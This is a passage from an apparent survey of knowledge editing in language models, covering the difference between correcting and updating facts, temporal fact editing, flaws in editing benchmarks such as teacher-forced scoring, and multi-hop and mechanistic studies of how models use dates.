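Katsuno and Mendelzon also proposed attaching a time to each sentence. Let *t*<sub>1</sub> be a moment before the robot enters and *t*<sub>2</sub> a moment after it leaves. The starting belief, that exactly one of the two objects is on the floor, is about *t*<sub>1</sub>. The report adds that the book was on the floor at *t*<sub>1</sub>, which implies that the magazine wasn't. The robot's visit adds only that the book is on the floor at *t*<sub>2</sub>, which doesn't determine which object was there at *t*<sub>1</sub>.

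Friedman and Halpern go further and call the contrast between static and changing worlds somewhat misleading, because what matters is whether the sentences can change from true to false. "The block is on the table" can become false because it implicitly refers to the present, but adding a date, as in "At time 0 the block is on the table", prevents this. They show that if each undated sentence is replaced with a set of dated ones, Katsuno and Mendelzon's update comes very close to satisfying the AGM rules. It fails only the requirement for a complete ranking of possibilities by plausibility, which some versions of revision also drop. Much of the difference between revision and update therefore comes from the language used to describe the change.

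A true sentence that includes its date never has to be deleted. "Biden was president in 2023", for example, remained true after he left office. Someone might still learn in 2026 that a company's director took over in March 2019, not in May as recorded. Correcting the date is a revision, even though it concerns the past. Delgrande and colleagues make the same point about an agent who investigates a past event to find out what happened.

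Friedman and Halpern also find a weakness in updates without dates. Katsuno and Mendelzon's rules always attribute a new observation to a recent change. Suppose a company gets a new director in January and a system first reads about her in June. Without her start date, a system that follows these rules will place the handover shortly before the article and credit her predecessor with five months of her decisions.

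### An update as two entries

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *History Matters*, brought the distinction into knowledge editing. They add two times to the fact triple:

$$(s,\; r,\; o,\; t_s,\; t_u)$$

The fact holds from *t<sub>s</sub>* until *t<sub>u</sub>*, and *t<sub>u</sub>* stays empty while the fact is still true. For the handover of January 2025, an update ends one entry and starts another:

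$$(\text{United States, president, Joe Biden, 2021, –}) \;\rightarrow\; (\text{United States, president, Joe Biden, 2021, 2025})$$

$$\text{new entry: } (\text{United States, president, Donald Trump, 2025, –})$$

A correction, unlike an update, replaces the object. When (Barack Obama, birthplace, Kenya) becomes (Barack Obama, birthplace, Hawaii), Kenya is not the right answer for any earlier period. The dates also distinguish Trump's first term (2017 to 2021) from his second.

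Yin and colleagues argue that editing research had treated corrections and updates alike, overwriting the old fact in both cases. In one of their examples, a MEMIT edit that added to GPT-J the fact that Biden had succeeded Trump also erased the fact that Trump had been president. They built a benchmark, AToKe, to measure such losses, and a method that writes both the old and the new fact into the model.

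They divide the two kinds of change slightly differently from the logicians. They count "evolving cognitive paradigms" as a reason for updating, which seems to include changes of scientific opinion. But when physicists abandon a law, this is a revision under AGM, because the law was never true. A model should still be able to say that physicists once accepted the law, but their acceptance doesn't mean that it used to hold.

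### Why "current" goes out of date

An undated question gets its date from the moment when someone asks it. If the dated entries are complete, the right answer at time *t* is

$$\text{current}(s, r, t) = o \quad \text{such that} \quad t_s \le t < t_u$$

where an empty *t<sub>u</sub>* sets no upper limit. "Who is president of the United States?" leads to Biden if *t* is in 2023 and to Trump if *t* is in 2026. An undated edit stores only the answer for the day of the edit. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and a model that has learned to complete "The president of the United States is" with his name will go on doing so after that date. The edit will then be as stale as the training text it was meant to fix. "Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025" will still be true.

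Even a dated entry may need updating, because an empty *t<sub>u</sub>* can only mean that the fact still held when somebody last checked. Yin and colleagues allow for this with edits that change only the end date, such as one that extends Biden's entry from 2022 to 2023. The first date was the latest year in their data, and Biden was still in office, so the same position in the notation sometimes holds the end of a term and sometimes the date of the last information. A model would need to distinguish these to answer well in 2030, when the best it could do without new information is to say who was president when its information ended.

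### What an edit request leaves out

The usual request, to change (*s*, *r*, *o*) to (*s*, *r*, *o*\*), doesn't specify whether the change is a correction or an update. One stock example changes the Space Needle's location from Seattle to London. This could mean that the tower has always stood in London, which would be a correction, or that someone moved it there, say last year, which would be an update.

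| Question | After a correction | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Space Needle? | London | London |
| Where was it in 2000? | London | Seattle |
| Could a photograph from 1990 show it in Seattle? | No | Yes |
| Did anyone move it? | No | Yes |

The edit covers only the first row. Sometimes the relation is enough to tell whether a fact has changed or the model was always wrong, since a country's president changes over time but a person's birthplace doesn't. But if a model has the wrong employer for someone, the person may have changed jobs or the model may have been wrong from the start.

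Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) call this sort of gap the problem of missing context, one of twelve open problems with editing that they describe in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. An edit consists of a prompt and an answer, with no source, evidence or conversation to help interpret it. They don't single out missing dates, but a date, or the words "has moved to", would be the kind of context they have in mind. Friedman and Halpern raise a similar objection to the logicians' rules, which assume that an observation carries no information beyond the sentence itself.

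Three more of the twelve problems bear on the difference between corrections and updates. One is that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, they could plausibly live in several other places, with little reason to prefer one. Knowing that this is an update would establish that the prime minister once lived there, but not where they live now.

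Hase and colleagues point out that almost all tests of editing change a true answer to a false one, although earlier research found that implanting falsehoods is easier than fixing mistakes. They suggest testing on events after the training cutoff, but question whether such edits resemble correcting older facts that the model has wrong. A method that is good at updating who is president may therefore be poor at correcting a long-standing error.

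The last of the three is that models may never have learned how to change their beliefs. Pretraining uses a fixed collection of text, and later training rewards truthful answers according to a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires the model to take in a change over time. A few steps of gradient descent towards "Trump" could make that name more probable without systematically adjusting what the model believes about Biden.

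Hase and colleagues treat editing as belief revision throughout. They list keeping up with a changing world and fixing factual mistakes as applications of the same technique, a conflation that Yin and colleagues criticised. This conflation also affects how Hase and colleagues measure an ideal response to an edit.

### A test against an ideal reasoner

Nobody can say exactly what an edit to a real model should do to every related belief. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a small transformer, with 83 million weights, on an artificial world in which they could calculate this. The training text contained 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people and things from Wikidata, such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". Some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation. Sentences about the same fact sometimes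 had different objects, but the correct object was always the most frequent. The model learned more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 true facts.

The ideal reasoner was a Bayesian model that learned by counting. If *c<sub>o</sub>* is the number of sentences that give object *o* for a subject and relation, and there are *k* possible objects, its probability for *o* is

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \frac{1 + c_o}{k + \sum_{o'} c_{o'}}$$

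An edit counted as a batch of additional sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new object at least 95 per cent probable. The reasoner then worked out the effect on a dependent fact, such as an occupation *o<sub>d</sub>*, by averaging over the possible places of education *o<sub>u</sub>*:

$$P(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} P(o_d \mid o_u)\, P(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose there are only two universities, A and B, and seven sentences place a woman at A and one at B. The reasoner gives A a probability of 8/10 and B 2/10. An edit that raises B to 95 per cent (152/160) needs 150 more sentences placing her there. Suppose also that 80 per cent of A's graduates and 10 per cent of B's become film producers, and the rest become politicians. The edit then lowers the probability that she is a producer from 66 to 13.5 per cent. The reasoner now expects her to be a politician, although no sentence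 in the edit mentioned her occupation.

Hase and colleagues made 5,000 such edits to the language model with LoRA, using rank-one changes to its MLP layers. After the edits, the model agreed with the reasoner on 100 per cent of the edited facts, after rounding, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model's agreement with the reasoner on that question fell from 97 per cent to 1 per cent. Its probabilities on these questions also moved further from the reasoner's, with the average gap growing from 0.34 to 0.59. The model could also assign a high probability to the edited sentence without accepting the same sentence followed by "is true".

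The model was small and had never properly learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, so its logical inconsistencies partly predate the edits. Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method and accept that a larger model might do better. The 1 per cent result is still a striking failure, because the model had learned the dependent facts well and the edit had changed the fact it targeted.

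The ideal reasoner is also limited when facts change, because it counts an edit as more evidence about one unchanging fact. Friedman and Halpern note that Bayesian reasoning of this kind assumes static propositions, as AGM does. Suppose that 39 sentences name Biden as president and an edit adds 1,000 that name Trump. With two candidates, the reasoner gives Biden a probability of 40/1,041, about 4 per cent. The 39 sentences were all correct when written, yet the reasoner treats them as errors that better evidence has outweighed. To represent a change of president, it would need a separate count for each period. The experiment therefore shows how far an edited model falls short of a good reviser, but not how it would compare with a good updater.

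### Leaving history to the records

Many users only need to know how things are now. Someone who asks a company's assistant for its opening hours doesn't want last year's, and even Yin and colleagues say only that people "sometimes" want to know who the former president was. Also, if an editor has to write both the old and new facts into the weights, each update requires more changes, and repeated changes can damage a model.

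Although Hase and colleagues defend editing, two of the problems they describe support this view. An agent that spent all its time making its beliefs coherent would never get anything done, so it is reasonable to accept some incoherence in order to act. And if a language model is more like a database than a believer, the people who maintain it are responsible for its consistency, and they could keep the history elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also discuss Pinter and Elhadad, who recommend exploring alternatives to editing, including updating the document stores that retrieval systems use. ERASE, which revises its own store of facts, already records when each fact was true.

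This is a good argument for leaving a model ignorant of the past, at least in narrow tools. But overwriting can also give the model false beliefs about the past, which is worse. A model that correctly named Biden as the president for 2023 before an edit may name Trump afterwards, which even an operator with no interest in history would not want. The error can also affect answers to related questions, such as who nominated Ketanji Brown Jackson to the Supreme Court in 2022. If the model is given a 2023 article that calls Biden the president, it may treat the correct statement as a mistake. Records help only when the system looks them up, and even then the model may answer from its memory instead of the document in its prompt.

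The objection is stronger as advice about where to store facts. The distinction between correction and update doesn't require the timeline to be in the weights. An operator can leave an older model unedited, so it keeps what it learned about Biden's term, and add a document that gives the date of the handover. This overwrites nothing true, but the model then has to combine the two sources correctly.

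## Do the consequences of an edit follow?

To change who a model names as US president, an editor usually works from one sentence, "The president of the United States is". Most tests ask the model to complete that sentence or a close variant, but users ask other questions too. The questions below are ordered from closest to the edited sentence to furthest from it, with the answers a model should give before and after an edit from Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

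| Distance from the edit | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | The president of the United States is … | Biden | Trump |
| A free answer | Who is the president of the United States? Answer in your own words. | Biden | Trump |
| A paraphrase | Who is the American head of state? | Biden | Trump |
| A reversal | Of which country is Donald Trump president? | None | The United States |
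| The new fact and one other | Who is married to the American president? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump |
| Two new facts and two others | How many years older is the president than the vice-president? | About 22 | About 38 |

The last question assumes a second edit, which changes the vice-president from Kamala Harris to J. D. Vance. How far down the table an edited model keeps answering correctly depends partly on the editing method and partly on how the tester scores the answers. The scoring makes a large difference as early as the second row.

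### Scores that give away the answer

A model normally writes an answer one token at a time, reading its own earlier tokens as it goes. Under teacher forcing, the tester replaces those earlier tokens with the correct ones. Let *x* be the question, *y*\* the correct answer and *ŷ* the model's output. The model's choice for token *j* is then

$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_{j-1}) \quad \text{(free answer)}$$

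$$\hat y_j = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{j-1}) \quad \text{(teacher forcing)}$$

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that, under teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the question and the whole correct answer together, so the model predicts every token in one pass. This can give a failed edit partial credit. Suppose the new answer should be "Donald Trump" but the model still answers "Joe Biden". When the model answers freely, it gets neither word right. Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong, but the tester supplies "Donald" and the model continues with "Trump". If the score is the share of matching words, the failed edit earns 50 per cent. Teacher forcing is reasonable in training, where the full text is there to learn from, but a user has no correct answer to supply.

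Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and similar habits inflate editing scores. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three common question-answering benchmarks, and edited only answers that the model had got wrong. They tried six editors on three models with seven or eight billion weights, making one edit at a time and scoring the result in two ways. The usual test poses the bare question, applies teacher forcing, cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and counts matching tokens. The stricter test adds an instruction to the question, lets the model write until it stops naturally, and has a second model judge the whole answer.

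On Llama-2-7b-chat, the editors corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of the answers under the stricter test and about 96 per cent under the usual one. Little of this gap is due to the new questions, because average scores across editors and models also fell on the old test sets, from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent on zsRE and from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on CounterFact.

Yang and colleagues changed the habits separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b to find out which ones mattered. Their results can be arranged in steps from the usual test to the stricter one, with each figure giving the percentage of edits that count as successful.

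| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Add an instruction to the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Drop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Have a model judge the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

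Yang and colleagues single out teacher forcing in their summary, but the last step lowered scores the most for every editor except GRACE. The two habits are connected, since teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer. Without a fixed length, one edited model correctly answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", but then added that this ends at noon on April 2nd. Another kept repeating the name of Wilhelm Röntgen, who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. These are bad answers, but they contain the new fact, so the strict score understates how often the edited models gave it. GRACE, by contrast, mostly stopped working as soon as the question came with an instruction.

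When Yang and colleagues left 1,000 edits in place, the average success rate fell to about 9 per cent. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5 per cent. Researchers have begun to change how they test edits in response. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites their work and uses freely generated answers as a core measure.

### The facts around an edit

Tests that use paraphrases or free answers still check only the edited fact. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested models on related facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent facts from Wikidata and 2,000 invented changes, 1,000 of which are about popular subjects. They illustrate their six kinds of question with an edit that gives the musician Prince a brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

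| Kind of test | What the edited model should say |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's brother |
| Composition with the new object | Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings |
| Composition with another subject | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
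| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The scores cover only edits that succeeded and questions the model had answered correctly before editing. Even so, the weight editors averaged between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the set of facts. They scored at least 86.8 per cent on questions that used another name for the subject. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation, which includes reversals of symmetric relations such as "sibling", and about 38 per cent on each kind of composition. MEND scored 39.1 per cent on logical generalisation but only 17.0 and 13.6 per cent on the two kinds of composition. Two larger models, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, did better when the new fact was given in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", than after a ROME edit. The average gain was more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and 29 points for LLaMA.

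The consequences of an edit were less likely to follow when the subject was well known. ROME's score for logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that models hold more facts connected with a popular subject, so more of them have to change after an edit. If so, facts about the American presidency would be among the hardest to edit consistently.

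In samples of 200 failures after ROME edits, the model gave its original answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, it wrote something like "unknown", named a wrong object or produced unrelated text. So the edits often disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

Later work reports similar problems. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalisation as the most challenging category. In their progress report, Yao and colleagues note that AlphaEdit scored 91.13 per cent on paraphrases with Llama 3, but they find that edited models often return to the old answer, or give a confused one, when asked about the fact indirectly.

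### Conclusions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on chains of two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well. The benchmark's two parts are MQuAKE-CF, which uses false edits, and MQuAKE-T, which uses 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Each case has three wordings of the question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-J on MQuAKE-CF.

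| Model | All facts in the chain recalled | Question answered directly | Answered with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |

A score of 7.4 per cent looks as if ROME failed on more than nine questions in ten. But the unedited model, which could recall every single fact, failed on six in ten. A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose that a model answers correctly when it recalls all the facts and also manages to combine them, and that editing doesn't affect its ability to combine. The expected score after ROME is then

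$$0.846 \times 40.5 \approx 34.3$$

Without written reasoning, ROME scored about 27 points below the expected score. When the model wrote out the intermediate steps, the expected score was 33.4 and ROME fell about 13.5 points short, about half the earlier gap. So the edit did real damage, though much less than one would infer from the raw score.

The 40.5 per cent may overstate how well the unedited model reasons. Newspapers often mention the prime minister's wife, so the model may know her name without combining facts. After an edit, it has to work the answer out. But GPT-J could reason from the new facts when given them, scoring 38.9 per cent with a method that kept the edits as text and split each question into parts.

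ROME did no better with facts that had really changed. On MQuAKE-T, the edited GPT-J recalled all the new facts, but when answering directly it got only 0.3 per cent of the multi-step questions right, down from 34.3 per cent before editing. With written reasoning it got 11.3 per cent right, down from 46.8 per cent. MEND did much better with written reasoning, at 38.2 per cent.

These were old models, and results on MQuAKE-T are harder to interpret with newer ones. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, tested five unedited models on its questions, and the models answered between 35 and 76 per cent correctly. A correct answer after an edit may therefore not be due to the edit. Their own test set, CRAFT, comes from recent Chinese government statistics and company accounts, and the same models answered at most 1.8 per cent of it correctly.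 Each of its reasoning questions needs two edits. For example, the model has to work out a company's debt ratio from its new total assets and total liabilities.

After a sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME scored 4.3 per cent on the edited company figures and 7.6 per cent on questions that combined them. The second score should not exceed the first, so guesses or partly matching answers probably earned some credit. KEDAS, developed by the researchers who ran the test, trains the model to use edits retrieved as text. It scored 99.9 per cent on the company figures but 56.0 per cent on the questions that combined them, and 81.2 per cent on combinations of government statistics. Arithmetic errors may explain part of the remaining gap, because a model that has both figures but divides them wrongly gets no credit.

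### Training on the consequences

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, argue that models can't use new facts in reasoning because their training only requires them to repeat those facts. Their method makes a model practise questions in which the new fact is a step on the way to something else:

1. Google's Gemini 3 writes a short news story reporting the change, for instance that Robert Sterling, an invented person, has become chief executive of McDonald's.
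2. The model to be edited recalls related facts it already knows and writes 30 to 40 questions that combine them with the new one, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't need the new fact.
3. The model answers these questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A copy of the model, with a LoRA addition, trains to give the same answers. Nine times out of ten, it doesn't see the story.

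If *c* is the story, *q* a question and *r* the response, the training in step 4 minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\theta}(r \mid c, q) \,\|\, P_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\right)$$

where θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights with the addition. The term is zero when the copy responds without the story exactly as the original does with it.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1-70B. To test realistic changes, they built FictBio, which has 38 new facts, such as invented heads of government. They also used 341 false edits from MQuAKE-CF. In both sets, they kept only cases that the unedited models could solve with the old facts, so failures after editing are less likely to come from an inability to do the reasoning.

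The table gives percentages for Qwen3 when it reasons in writing before answering. ICE, an earlier method, trains a model to answer direct questions as it would if the new fact were in its prompt. The "direct questions" rows use Gao and colleagues' training procedure with questions that ask only for the new fact.

| Method | FictBio: new fact recalled | FictBio: multi-step, mostly one new fact | FictBio: two or three new facts | MQuAKE-CF: multi-step |
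|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| ICE | 83.3 | 50.5 | 45.8 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.5 | 83.5 | 37.5 | 27.1 |
| Direct questions, answers only | 98.2 | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 |
| Direct questions, with reasoning | 100.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| Multi-step questions, answers only | 98.2 | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions, with reasoning | 100.0 | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 |

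AlphaEdit's recall is low when the edited model writes out its reasoning before answering. Without that reasoning, the model gave the new fact 96.5 per cent of the time. An edit that works only when the model answers immediately is of limited use in a model built to reason first.

The multi-step questions helped most with the false edits, raising the best score from 60.8 to 83.0 per cent. For realistic changes, training on direct questions reached 92.0 per cent, 2.4 points below multi-step training. The larger gain, from 84.4 to 99.0, comes from a set of 32 questions, so it represents about five more correct answers. On a third test set, ReCoE, which requires operations such as counting and sorting, multi-step training scored 78.9 per cent without written reasoning, against 65.5 for direct questions and 41.8 for AlphaEdit. However, the training questions are much like those in the tests,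 so these results are weaker evidence of whether a model would use a new fact unprompted in some other task.

Stories worked better than bare statements of the same facts. When the model was given a bare statement, its reasoning sometimes included a remark that the statement conflicted with its knowledge but that it had to go along with it, and the copy learned to reason this way too. In one example, both versions of the edited model were asked who leads the country where Robert Sterling runs a fast-food chain. Another edit had made the fictional Nathaniel Thorne president of the United States. The model trained on stories answered "Nathaniel Thorne", while the one trained on bare statements identified McDonald's and the United States but then answered "Joseph R. Biden".

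Implausible edits could fail even with stories. One model stated that Harry Kendall Thaw had married the film director Vishal Bhardwaj, as an edit had taught it, then described this as fictional and reverted to what it had learned before the edit. This suggests that results on false edits may underestimate how well a model would accept a true update.

Gao and colleagues also split the edits into five batches and trained on them one after another. Scores on earlier batches fell gradually but stayed well above the other methods'. With at most 341 edits in total, this is a much less demanding test than the runs of thousands of edits that developers of weight editors report. Editing didn't lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the models occasionally applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

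### Which answers ought to change?

Every score for consequences assumes that the tester knows what follows from the edit. If an edit changes the president from Biden to Trump, it is easy to say who the president's wife should now be, but harder to say whether the vice-president should change too. The new triple doesn't mention the vice-president. Someone who knows how American elections work would infer that Kamala Harris has probably left office, but couldn't tell from the edit alone who replaced her. A model that still names Harris doesn't contradict the edit, though its answer is probably wrong.

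Cohen and colleagues run into this problem themselves. They say that moving Rome from Italy to France should change both the country where the Colosseum stands and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum would then be in France, but the language wouldn't change, at least if the edit is an update, because a new border doesn't change what people speak at home. Their treatment of Prince's family is also inconsistent. In one example, they say that giving Prince a new brother, Carminowe, should leave Prince's mother unchanged, but a rule they give elsewhere derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother. Under that rule, either Prince or Carminowe needs a new mother, unless they are half-brothers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

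Gao and colleagues removed the worst cases, including a marriage between people born centuries apart. Zhong and colleagues had to repair their main set of questions in 2024 because some of the edits conflicted with each other. Hase and colleagues argue that some of the claims researchers have edited, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too imprecise. It's hard to say what else would have to be true if the share were a third.

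Even where the right answer is clear, a wrong one counts against the edit only if the model could otherwise have got it right. For the question about the president's wife, a tester would need to check four things:

- The unedited model answers "Jill Biden", so it can handle the question with the old fact.
- The unedited model knows that Donald Trump is married to Melania Trump.
- The unedited model answers "Melania Trump" when the prompt says that Trump is now president.
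- The edited model names Trump as president in a free answer.

If all four conditions hold and the edited model still gets the wife wrong, the edit is the likely cause. Existing studies check some of these conditions. Gao and colleagues' filter checks the first, and Zhong and colleagues make sure the model knows the unedited facts in each chain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately. It also distinguishes edits to the first step, as with the president's wife, from edits to the second, as in "Who is president of the country where Mount Rushmore stands?" Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, but they use this as a rival editing method rather than to select fair questions.

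A tester who can't make these checks for each question can at least compare edited facts with facts the model learned in ordinary training. GPT-J correctly answered 40.5 per cent of multi-step questions about facts from its training, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on edited facts.

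## Can an edited model tell what is true now from what was true then?

After an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, a model should still answer "Biden" when asked who was president in 2023. If it doesn't, the edit may have overwritten that fact, or the model may never have known it. A right answer may not show that the model kept its earlier knowledge, because some methods write the old fact into the model along with the new one. Studies that use dated questions vary considerably in how well they separate these cases.

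### The first test

Yin and colleagues built AToKe from YAGO, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia and other sources. They collected chains of facts that share a subject and relation, such as the successive American presidents, and dropped those that GPT-J couldn't recall, which left 8,820. In each chain, they treated the latest fact GPT-J could recall as the model's present and edited forwards from there. If that fact was Barack Obama's presidency, the first edit changed the president to Donald Trump, from 2017 to 2021. They also added an invented successor to the end of every chain, so that each included a fact no model had learned in training.

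Some questions give dates, such as "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?" Others use words such as "current" or "previous term". The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly after a single edit. The last three rows show results with METO, which is explained below.

| Method | Current fact, dated | Same, reworded | "Current" | Historical fact, dated | "Previous" |
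|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 80.47 | 40.56 | 32.46 | 1.73 | 0.68 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 97.01 | 81.64 | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 92.23 | 75.31 | 2.22 | 1.21 |
| MEND with METO | 83.26 | 33.45 | 25.41 | 30.14 | 30.17 |
| ROME with METO | 99.95 | 93.78 | 78.88 | 20.25 | 16.29 |
| MEMIT with METO | 86.40 | 85.32 | 74.07 | 30.31 | 24.32 |

After an ordinary ROME edit, the model correctly answered 99.99 per cent of the dated questions about the current fact and 2.41 per cent of those about the historical one. The first figure slightly overstates ROME's performance because these questions repeat the prompt used to make the edit, but the model still scored 97.01 per cent on reworded ones. Yin and colleagues included the dates in the edit prompt for every method, but with ROME this was not enough to preserve the earlier fact.

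Several edits along the same chain did even more damage, because each edit wiped out the one before it. Yin and colleagues edited a model from one holder of a post to the next until the chain ended, then asked it about all the earlier holders. With every editing method, the model answered at most 0.3 per cent of the questions correctly.

### Editing the old fact as well

METO, which stands for Multi-Editing with Time Objective, is Yin and colleagues' remedy. It works with any of the existing editors and has three steps:

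1. Ask the model for the fact it currently holds, for example that Obama is president.
2. Edit in both the old fact and the new one, each with its dates.
3. Edit in the dates as answers too, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" leads to "2017 to 2021".

With METO, MEMIT's score on dated historical questions rose from 2.22 to 30.31 per cent, but its score on dated current questions fell from 99.66 to 86.40 per cent. ROME lost almost nothing on current questions but gained less on historical ones. After a chain of edits, MEMIT with METO answered 21.93 per cent of the historical questions correctly.

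METO also takes longer than MEMIT. Huang and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per record for METO on LLaMA-3 and 12 for MEMIT, counting four edits per record. Because METO writes the old fact into the model again, its historical score measures how well it stores two dated facts rather than how much of the model's original knowledge survives.

### How much did the model know beforehand?

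Yin and colleagues don't report how the unedited GPT-J scored on the historical questions. The model had recalled the starting fact of each chain at least once, but a model can answer one wording correctly and fail on another. So it is unclear how far editing lowered the score, which was 2.41 per cent afterwards.

*Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) applied a stricter check, keeping a record only if the unedited GPT-J answered every wording of the question about the old fact correctly and every wording about the new one incorrectly. Only 144 of AToKe's 8,819 records passed (Yin and colleagues count 8,820). The paper also found that 83 per cent of AToKe's records are about which team an athlete plays for, so its averages are weak evidence about presidents or chief executives.

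For these 144 records, they report scores of 90.97 per cent on current facts and 29.86 per cent (43 records) on historical ones, which they label as results for their own method, SPIKE. But the scores they give for comparison on the unfiltered records, 99.95 and 20.25 per cent, are identical to Yin and colleagues' scores for ROME with METO, so it is uncertain which method the comparison is about.

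Their own benchmark, MTKE, gives clearer evidence. It covers 44 relations, and 467 records with dates of matching precision passed the check. These records were chosen so that the unedited GPT-J knew all the historical answers. Although METO's edits included the old fact, the edited model answered only 19 per cent of the historical questions correctly when METO was combined with ROME, 22 per cent with MEND and 27 per cent with MEMIT. These results support Yin and colleagues' original claim better than their own experiment does.

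### Where a model applies the date

To find out why edits have this effect, Huang and colleagues examined how an unedited model answers a dated question. They used causal tracing on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, but added noise to the subject and the date separately. They needed facts that the model could already date correctly, so the results describe facts it handles well. Only 533 records from their new benchmark qualified, and they averaged over 500 of them.

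When the noise was on the subject, restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of its name again had the strongest effect, up to 0.549. Restoring these outputs made almost no difference when the noise hid the date. Information about the date reached the end of the prompt through attention, with the largest effect, 0.356, at layer 10.

Huang and colleagues also compared the hidden states for pairs of prompts that differed only in their date, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. At the subject's last token, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above from layer 4 to layer 8. At the end of the prompt, it rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and then fell to about 0.70 in the upper ones. They conclude that early layers retrieve information about the United States without regard to time, and that later layers use the date to select a president.

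Hossain and colleagues also link dates to the later layers. They took a hidden state from a prompt with a date and inserted it into a run whose prompt had no date. Doing this at one of these layers changed the outdated answer to the newer one in 72 to 85 per cent of cases.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They removed connections from a model one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. In Llama-2-7b-chat, two heads, in layers 15 and 18, mattered for almost every kind of fact tied to a date but not for facts that never change. These heads, which Park and colleagues call temporal heads, respond to dates such as "In 2004" and to descriptions such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

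Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer for a given date from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent and left the score for unchanging facts almost the same (61.8 and 61.7). The drop was 2.6 points in a Qwen model and 9.4 in Phi-3-mini. The heads therefore help the models date facts, but the models keep most of this ability without them. The models confused office-holders most in years close to a handover. Park and colleagues report that strengthening the heads' output can change which answer a model gives for a year, without rewriting any stored fact.

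One of Huang and colleagues' experiments complicates the claim that dates act late. In an edited LLaMA-3, they stopped the last token from attending to the date in some layers. Doing this in layers 2 to 8 reduced the share of records for which the model got both the current and the historical answer right from 74 to 23 per cent. Doing it in layers 9 to 15 or 16 to 31 had almost no effect, although tracing had shown the date's strongest effect at layer 10, and the attention heads Park and colleagues had identified were at layers 15 and 18 of an older Llama model. So the last token must pick up the date early, even if the date changes the answer only later.

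### A key that hardly depends on the date

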